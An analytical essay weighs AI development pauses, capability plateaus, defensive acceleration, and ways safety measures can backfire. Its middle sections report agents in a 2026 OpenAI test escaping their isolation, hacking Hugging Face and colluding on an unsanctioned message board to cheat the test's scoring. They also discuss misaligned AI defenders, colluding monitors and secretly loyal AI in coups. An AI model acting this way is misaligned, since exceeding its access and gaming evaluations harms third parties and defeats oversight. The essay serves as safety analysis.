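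American labs have only a small lead over Chinese ones. Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business AI use, measured by text processed, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). Companies choose these models mainly for their price, so this growth isn't itself displacement caused by restrictions. But a developer outside an American restriction would already have a market.

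We can't tell from this how large the gap would have been without the controls. A lead of six to twelve months could mean that they kept China from catching up, or that they achieved little. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat while making them more efficient and more determined to produce their own chips.

By Amodei's figures, a halt of more than a year that bound only American companies would probably put a Chinese developer in the lead. But if Chinese developers owe much of their speed to American research and to training on the outputs of American models, the halt would slow them too, and it would shift much less development to China than the size of the American lead suggests.

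### The company pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down* reports that in June the company warned that a unilateral pause nobody could verify might let the least cautious developers take the lead. This is the displacement argument, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in continuing development.

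Companies nevertheless paused some training. In August, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

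On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and might delay it further. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He called the six-week training delay "very substantial", and by his figures it is about 12% to 23% of the American lead over China.

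Rivals made progress in this period, but there is little sign that the pauses caused it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, but it must have begun work on them well before then. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that, among some 120,000 companies that use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, Anthropic's share of spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September. OpenAI therefore gained share over a period that included its own August pause and ended before Anthropic's November delay. Cheaper models explain much of the change, but some customers also objected to the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that caution loses some business.

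Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is a better example of restraint that sacrificed an advantage. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this but is sceptical about the November delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. In an October filing, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9.

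These pauses were too short to test the critics' main claims. Few researchers would change countries over a six-week delay, and at Belrose's rate chips improve by only about 3% in that time.

### Can restraint spread?

Defenders of pauses reply that competitors copy caution as well as speed. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. In September he proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But promising access is a much smaller commitment than postponing a model, and the leading companies were still launching products in early October.

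In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place. The number of competitors also matters. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) notes that as a group grows, each member gains less from its own restraint while the temptation to defect stays the same. Caution should therefore spread more easily among four American companies than among dozens of labs in several countries.

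Other critics fear that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the frontier labs just as others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. That would happen if the rules also held smaller firms back, or were too expensive for them to follow once they reached the frontier. If the rules exempted smaller firms, as Amodei proposes, those firms could close the gap, and the problem would instead be that AI development shifts to them.

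Defenders also argue that weak rules build the capacity to enforce strong ones. A government that registers large training runs and receives incident reports knows which developers it would have to stop. If evaluators already work inside the companies, outsiders could check whether the companies were complying with the next pause. But weak rules might also make politicians feel that they had already dealt with the problem. Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to accept a large one, with mixed results.

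Belrose's remaining objection was that a pause would damage alignment research by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought were already fairly well aligned. That objection has weakened since 2023. A pause now would leave researchers with agents that have broken into other organisations' computers, so they would have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study. Safety work also continued during the 2026 pauses. OpenAI moved safety research to its secure systems first, and Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. During a very long pause, though, researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from the existing models.

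The table lists observations that would help to settle the dispute.

| What to observe | If pauses backfire | If restraint spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between restricted and unrestricted developers on the same tests | Closes faster than before | Closes no faster than before |
| Rivals' training schedules | They bring large runs forward | They adopt delays that outsiders can confirm |
| Researchers and computing power | Both move to unrestricted labs | Most stay where they are |
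| Capabilities after the restriction ends | Improve much faster than before it began | Improve at about the old rate |
| Weak rules | Companies use loopholes, and no stronger rules follow | Governments use the same inspectors and data to enforce stricter limits |

The first chance to check may come in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start its delayed run. It would support the defenders if another leading developer had postponed a run by then and let evaluators confirm the dates, and the critics if a rival had brought a run forward. But outsiders would need the rival's original schedule to tell whether it had moved the run up or had always planned it for December.

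## Capability plateaus and the risks of technological stagnation

If AI stopped improving everywhere, developers would have no race to win, and none could take the lead by ignoring a restriction. This could happen because progress reached a technical or economic limit, or because governments enforced a worldwide halt. Either way, humanity would still face dangers from existing AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and later inventions, without any help that better AI might have given.

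A *transition risk* comes from making a change, such as building superintelligence, and ends once the change is complete. A *state risk* comes from remaining in a dangerous situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the transition risk of surgery but still faces the state risk of dying from the disease.

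### How long a plateau stays safer

Suppose very powerful AI carries a one-time 10% risk of catastrophe and other causes carry a 0.1% risk every year. Suppose also that AI, if it went well, would remove those other risks completely. Under a permanent plateau, the chance of catastrophe within t years is

1 − 0.999ᵗ

This reaches 10% after about 105 years and 39% after 500. The plateau is therefore safer for about a century and more dangerous after that. Its h depends on how many years an analyst counts, as does the risk of capture during a long halt.

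The 0.1% figure is an assumption, not a measurement. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it as today's level of risk in a simulation and takes it from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The table shows how many years pass before a permanent plateau becomes the more dangerous option under other assumptions.

| Yearly risk from other causes | One-time AI risk of 5% | One-time AI risk of 10% | One-time AI risk of 30% |
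|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 513 | 1,054 | 3,567 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 105 | 356 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 21 | 71 |

Natural disasters add little to the risk of a plateau. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is less than one in 870,000 a year. If that were the only risk during a plateau, it would take more than 90,000 years to add up to a 10% existential risk from AI. The case against a plateau therefore rests almost entirely on dangers that people create.

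It also depends on how much AI would reduce those dangers. If successful AI only halved the yearly risk, the plateau would remain safer for about 210 years instead of 105. If AI left the yearly risk unchanged, the plateau would always be safer.

### Waiting for safer AI

A plateau doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose researchers could reduce the one-time AI risk by a tenth each year during a halt, from 10% to 9% in the first year and so on. Waiting lowers the total risk as long as each year's reduction in AI risk exceeds that year's background risk. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best time to build the AI is after about 22 years, when its risk has fallen to about 1% and the total risk, including the wait, is about 3%. If researchers could reduce the AI risk by only a hundredth each year, the best wait would be about ten years, and the total risk would still be almost 10%. A long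 halt is worthwhile only if safety research makes good progress during it.

Bostrom recommends much shorter waits because he counts the deaths of individual people, including deaths from ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

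(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97%. The yearly risk of death that he uses is 2.5%, which is 25 times the background risk in the example above. With a 10% AI risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula favours launching at once instead of after 22 years. His more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years once AGI is ready, because researchers could then test the actual system.

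The 97% figure is little help in judging whether a plateau prevents catastrophe, because the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom left the question of what timing would minimize existential risk for later work. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

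Bostrom also explains how a temporary halt could become permanent without anybody intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, younger people will have replaced them and will have the same reason to wait. Competition would normally end such a delay, so the danger is greatest when one dominant developer or a worldwide body controls the timing.

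### How economic growth could make the world safer

The examples so far assume that the background risk stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model how it might change as technology advances. They begin with a world in which the yearly risk, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk accumulated over all time is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ, with X as the exponent. Dividing by the speed accounts for how long humanity spends at each level of technology, so doubling the speed halves the risk it faces at each level.

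If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, the sum of the yearly risks is infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. If the yearly risk falls quickly enough, the sum is finite, and faster progress reduces it by getting humanity through the dangerous levels of technology sooner. Stagnation is the worst case because the yearly risk then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

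This doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe, so they add a planner who can spend money on safety. Technology makes it possible to consume A, but society consumes only a fraction x of that and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄Aᵅxᵝ 

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

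At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner starts spending on safety and the yearly risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea in economics that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

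Long-term survival is possible in this model only under two conditions. β must exceed α, which means that society could lower the risk by keeping consumption constant and spending all its growth on safety. γ must also exceed 1, which means that each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. Otherwise the planner never buys enough safety, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

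In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped advancing today and the risk stayed at 0.1%, it would take about 430 years to accumulate the 35% risk that the growing world faces over its entire future. So even in a model that favours growth, stagnation could look safer for centuries.

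### When slowing down is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when all technology speeds up or slows down together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve independently of other technology. If dangerous technology then grows slowly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving forever, but faster growth can reduce that chance to zero. AI may resemble this example if its capabilities improve much faster than laws and institutions can adapt. Slowing AI alone could then lower the risk, even if slowing medicine, energy and everything else would raise it.

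The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose developing each new technology is an experiment that might destroy the world. If running two experiments at once is as dangerous as running them one after the other, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If running them at once is more dangerous, going slower is safer. In both cases stopping completely is safest, because humanity never runs the remaining experiments.

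Safety spending makes it more likely that faster progress lowers this kind of risk too, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one measure can protect against many experiments at once. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

The economist Charles Jones treats the development of technology as the source of the risk. His 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarizes his two earlier models. In the 2016 model, people value their lives more as they get richer, so they have more to lose from the next experiment. The best policy may therefore be to slow the development of risky technology, or even to stop it and accept a plateau. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the same effect of wealth, but in their main model richer people spend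 money to make existing technology safer.

Jones (2024) models how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. In the model, fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Like Bostrom's result, this depends on AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so it doesn't show that building AI makes catastrophe less likely.

Jones's 2025 paper also gives a reason to doubt that growth will automatically make the world safer. If AI poses a baseline 1% risk of extinction over a decade, and spending could eliminate half of that risk, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of its income on reducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its income. They think this greatly understates the total effort because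 it leaves out regulation and measures with other purposes. Still, their argument for growth assumes that policy is or will become close to optimal, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse its conclusion.

### Whether the dangerous period would end

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that stagnation could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of technology. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay where they are. A civilization would be in that position if it could engineer pandemics but had not yet developed good defences against them.

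Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies two trends behind MacAskill's fear of stagnation. New ideas become harder to find, so progress requires more and more researchers. Fertility also falls as countries grow richer, so the supply of researchers may shrink. If AI could do research, progress would no longer depend on population. An AI plateau would therefore make stagnation in other fields more likely but not certain, since birth rates could recover and existing AI can already help scientists.

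MacAskill's argument supports continued technological progress only if progress can lead to a safer period. The *time of perils hypothesis* holds that existential risk is unusually high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) thinks this is probably false. His main concern is whether reducing existential risk today has enormous value, and he argues that it does only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

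If Thorstad is right, a plateau gives up less than MacAskill fears, because more advanced technology would not have made humanity safe. In the century example, AI would then not remove the background risk, so the plateau could keep its advantage indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer this kind of scepticism with an economic reason for risk to fall, but that reason depends on the policies and preferences assumed in their model.

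The topic page *Time of perils* lists other reasons from Carl Shulman. Settlements in space would protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. At least two of these require AI well beyond today's, so a plateau would rule them out. The AI police would also risk lock-in.

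Politics might end the dangerous period without better AI. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that humanity will probably develop global institutions that prevent wars between great powers, reduce arms races and make cooperation easier. These institutions need not form a single world state. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney in which several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.

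The total risk depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Jebari and Adler cite the political scientist Alexander Wendt's guess that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. At 0.1% a year, waiting 200 years carries an 18% risk, even if the danger then disappears. That is more than the one-time 10% AI risk but less than a 30% one. If the institutions did gain enough power to end the danger, somebody could capture them, so this way out of a plateau might lead to tyranny in the same way as worldwide coordination.

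### If AI stopped improving in late 2026

If AI capabilities stopped advancing at their late 2026 level, the result would be an *uneven plateau*, because dangerous tools would already exist while some of the defences against them would not. Agents as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face would still be available. Governments could still use AI to read messages, transcribe calls and search video for particular people. Nobody could recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

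Even if AI capabilities plateaued, these tools could also spread and become cheaper to run, so people could do more with them. If chips kept improving at the rate Belrose assumed, running the same model would cost about a sixteenth as much after ten years. A police force that could afford to monitor 1,000 people closely could then monitor 16,000 for the same money, if computing were the main cost.

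Bostrom says one way a pause could backfire is by prolonging exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced systems might have helped to reduce. He also thinks that AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous by spreading bioweapons, enabling swarms of autonomous drones, destabilizing politics or provoking a major war. He expects that if death rates changed dramatically around that time, they would more likely rise than fall.

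But a plateau would also give defenders time. Cybersecurity teams could use the same AI as attackers to find and repair flaws in important software, and attackers would not gain a better model every few months. Vaccine factories and better ventilation take years to build, so a pause in new threats could help biological defense too. Surveillance is harder to counter this way, because the government that benefits from it may also control the laws and police that could restrain it.

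Small changes in the annual background risk over time can matter more than its starting level. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year. If it grows by 2% a year as dangerous tools spread, the cumulative risk reaches 10% in about 57 years, compared with 105 years if the annual risk stays constant. If it shrinks by 1% a year as defences improve, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 9.5%, so even a permanent plateau is safer than a one-time 10% AI risk. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between computer security, biology and surveillance.

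Governments that choose a plateau could limit general capabilities while allowing research on vaccines or software repair, although they would need intrusive powers to enforce the limit. They could also lift the limit if the background risk began to rise. A plateau caused by technical limits would need no enforcement, but governments couldn't lift it when they wanted better defences, and an unexpected discovery could end it before anybody was ready.

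## AI defences that create new misalignment and power risks

AI-enabled defence depends on AI strengthening defenders as fast as it strengthens attackers. If it did, defenders might not need a plateau. Besides repairing software and watching for new pathogens, AI systems might run security forces and oversee other AI, which would give them weapons and wide access to infrastructure.

### Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

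In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for *defensive acceleration*, which means deliberately developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He also feared a world government that nobody could escape. He described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants by facial recognition and arrest them weeks later. Putting all AI under one powerful organisation might stop a race, but it would give that organisation the same tools. Defensive technology appeals to him partly because many people can build and own it. He thinks that countries protected by the sea have tended to be freer than peoples of the open steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered,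 and that better defences could give everyone some of the same protection.

Buterin accepts that many of these technologies would arrive too late if very powerful AI is five years away. His forecasts range from five years to 500, so he thinks some slow projects are still worth starting. He also doubts that a balance between many AI systems would last. A leader that is twice as powerful as its rival stays twice as powerful if all the systems grow exponentially at the same rate, but it pulls away if growth speeds up as systems improve.

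By January 2025 he had added a fallback. Bitcoinist reports that he would support a worldwide "soft pause" if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak. The most powerful computers would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running, and those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Somebody could capture this system of worldwide coordination.

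### Weapons that are easier to build than to stop

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because it has to work against every kind of weapon, and some, probably including biological weapons, are much easier to build than to stop. Defenders also can't rely on deterrence, since a suicide terrorist doesn't fear retaliation. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row.

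Defenders probably have the best odds in computer security, because a repair removes a flaw for good. In spring 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws, before releasing it more widely. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, reports that Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla has fixed them all. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, thinks the model favours attackers. Both could be right about different targets. Mozilla can send a repair to its users within days, while a hospital may run old equipment that nobody updates. The 271 repairs also don't show how many flaws remain.

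Nobody can repair human bodies as quickly as software, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Some biological defences, such as cleaner indoor air, don't need a vaccine. Barnett and Scher think monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at little cost. These measures would lower l, the risk of a leak, but good software can't make up for a pandemic that they fail to stop.

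### Misaligned defenders

A misaligned AI cyber defender could do more harm than a misaligned assistant that drafts emails, because it already has permission to change software on thousands of machines and acts too fast for a person to approve each step. Operators would hesitate to switch it off during an attack, which is when it might be most dangerous. It may also control the alarms that would reveal its misconduct.

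Suppose 5% of advanced systems are misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe while a misaligned defender has a 20% chance. Using a system as a defender instead of an assistant raises the risk it poses from 0.05% to 1%. To be worth using, the defender would have to reduce other risks by at least 0.95 percentage points.

Much of this danger disappears if AI helps to build a defence but doesn't run it. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* describes Buterin's support for AI-assisted *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification. A simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but the engineers' specification can still be incomplete or wrong. This option is risk-superior where it is available, though it can't replace a system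 that has to respond to an attack within seconds.

Using one AI to watch another helps less if both have the same faults. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. Copies of the same model might even cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch, like the insider among Sagan's guards.

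### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents cooperated in roughly this way in July 2026, though as attackers rather than monitors. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

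Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

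The incident shows that capable agents can exceed their instructions on a large scale, and that putting copies in separate environments doesn't guarantee that they act separately. Both findings matter for a network of AI defenders. The incident is not evidence that the agents wanted power, because they were trying to beat a test.

It is less clear how often a defender in ordinary use would behave like this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for ChatGPT, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough for a defence with a million agents. If 10% misbehaved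 before the reduction, 0.1%, or a thousand agents, would misbehave after it.

In the following weeks, OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In its review, Anthropic found breaches of three organisations and traced them to misconfigured evaluations. This explains how the models reached those organisations, but not why they attacked them. METR wants independent researchers to look for deeper causes of the OpenAI incident, such as training that rewarded the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

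### Coups that need fewer people

A perfectly obedient defender creates a different danger because it would also obey people trying to seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building, which obedient robots would have done.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Somebody could also make an AI system secretly loyal to them, and it might pass on that loyalty when it helped train its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

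An AI defence programme could supply all of these. Its forces might answer to one commander, its software might come from one developer, and its strongest models might be available only to approved defenders. Anthropic's early restriction of Mythos probably protected the public, but restricting a much stronger model in the same way would give a few organisations an enormous advantage.

Replacing commanders with AI could greatly raise a coup's chances. If a plot needs ten commanders and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten comply is about 11%. If AI that always complies replaces eight of them, the chance of full compliance rises to 64%.

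Coup plotters could also lose control of the AI they use. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself. The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover may rise together, so an analyst who treats them as alternatives will underestimate the total risk.

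Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to powerful capabilities. For AI-run forces, that could mean buying systems from competing suppliers and requiring several officials to approve any domestic operation. Such checks would slow the forces in an emergency, which would give commanders a defensible reason to remove the checks.

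### Defences that threaten other countries

In a *security dilemma*, one country's attempt to protect itself makes another less safe, which then responds in a way that endangers both. Suppose a country has interceptors that can stop 30 nuclear warheads and its rival has 400. The interceptors are nearly useless against a full attack, but if the first country destroyed 95% of the rival's warheads in a surprise strike, the interceptors could stop the remaining 20. The rival may therefore build more missiles, or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 largely for this reason.

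AI defences could also weaken deterrence between rival governments. In Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario, deterrence works only if security at the main AI projects is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. An automated cyber defence that kept everyone out would end that deterrence. A government that could no longer hack a rival's data centre might bomb it or start racing to build advanced AI.

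Even a vaccine can be threatening, because a country that has secretly vaccinated its own people could release the disease with less fear. Sharing the vaccine would remove that threat. Sharing a tool that finds software flaws is riskier, because the recipient can use it to attack. Governments would do better to share the repairs instead.

### Would preventing small disasters cause a larger one?

Cappelen and Hawthorne, who helped to write the four-layer survival model, have also argued with Josh Dever that safety can backfire even if nobody abuses it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, only delay it until she is high enough to die. Their argument about AI has four premises:

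1. An AI safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

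It follows that people shouldn't take those safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because sterilizing them doesn't make them more dangerous. It would apply to an AI defence that stopped every moderate disaster while AI kept getting stronger.

Cappelen and colleagues argue against the reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Every safety measure, they say, depends on fallible people and devices, and safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous. They respond in much the same way to proposals to limit the damage from a failure, but concede that a climber might climb higher and still be safer if handles fixed to the rock both helped her up and let her break her fall. Some AI defences may work similarly. Clean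 indoor air, for instance, limits an outbreak whatever caused it.

The weakest point is what happens after a small failure. A climber who falls from four feet stops climbing, but AI developers may carry on. To test how much this matters, suppose AI is dangerous for twenty years. Humanity survives any failure in the first ten years, but a failure in the next ten destroys it. If people act on an early failure, they make AI safe for good. Otherwise, the yearly chance of failure stays the same. The table shows the resulting risk of destruction.

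| Chance that people heed early failures | 20% yearly chance of failure (poor safety) | 5% (moderate safety) | 1% (very good safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| 50% | 49% | 32% | 9% |
| 0% | 89% | 40% | 10% |

Moderate safety is worse than poor safety only in the top row. The two are equal when the chance that people heed early failures is about 77%. Very good safety is always best, although Cappelen and colleagues would reject that column because they assume a failure is certain.

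They consider a case where nobody learns from disasters. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. They agree that you should save it, even though the first successful attack would then be the larger one on the town. But they think AI may differ, because a small disaster could lead people to prevent the next one. If people can learn that much from a disaster, though, it is harder to defend the claim that a large failure is certain. The argument against preventing a small disaster is strongest if the disaster would teach people to stop building powerful AI and nothing else would.

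The 2026 incidents suggest that people do heed small failures, but unreliably. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, but a new lapse led to another pause in September. Axios also quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have brought an earlier response. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If later systems hide their failures better, people would learn even less from letting small failures happen. The attack killed nobody, so developers can learn from events far below the 10,000 deaths in the argument, including failures they deliberately provoke in well-isolated tests.

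### When safer AI encourages more dangerous AI

Safety work can also backfire through *risk compensation*, where developers, like Norman's drivers with seat belts, may take more risks once they feel protected. For example, a method that makes AI more reliable might lead a lab to release a more capable system than it otherwise would.

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled this for a single lab. C is the capability the lab chooses, S is the amount of safety work that other people have done, and the chance of survival is

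P = e^(−C/S)

If humanity survives, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where C is capability and k is how much the lab prefers life without the new AI to extinction. Otherwise the lab gets nothing. One more unit of capability raises the benefit by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab adds capability until these proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or chooses none if S is below k.

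In the table, k is 1. The last column also caps C at 3, either because the lab would have no use for more capability or because a rule forbids it.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | With C limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

Without the limit, more safety work always makes extinction more likely, because the lab uses it all to build more capable AI. With the limit, more safety work makes extinction more likely at first and then less likely. Trammell thinks aviation followed this second pattern. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Once aircraft were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further improvements saved lives, because airlines would have gained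 very little by flying more recklessly.

The results depend on the formula for P and on the lab knowing how much safety it has. Trammell doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI. The lab in this model also knowingly accepts the extra danger because it judges the benefits worth it. People who value the present world more, or expect less from AI, would choose a lower C and might reasonably object.

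A false sense of safety is worse, because a lab that believes a new defence has cut the risk by 90% when it has only halved it may build something far more dangerous than the defence can handle. Independent tests of how well defences work would therefore reduce the risk even if they didn't improve the defences. A firm limit on capability, set before the safety work begins, would go further and stop the lab from using the improvement to build more dangerous AI.

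## Comparing extinction, lasting tyranny and stagnation on one scale

An AI defence that fails may kill everyone, while a world inspectorate that fails may leave everyone alive under a dictator. Both are catastrophes, but we can't call a 5% chance of extinction safer than a 10% chance of tyranny just because the number is smaller, unless the two outcomes are equally bad and equally permanent.

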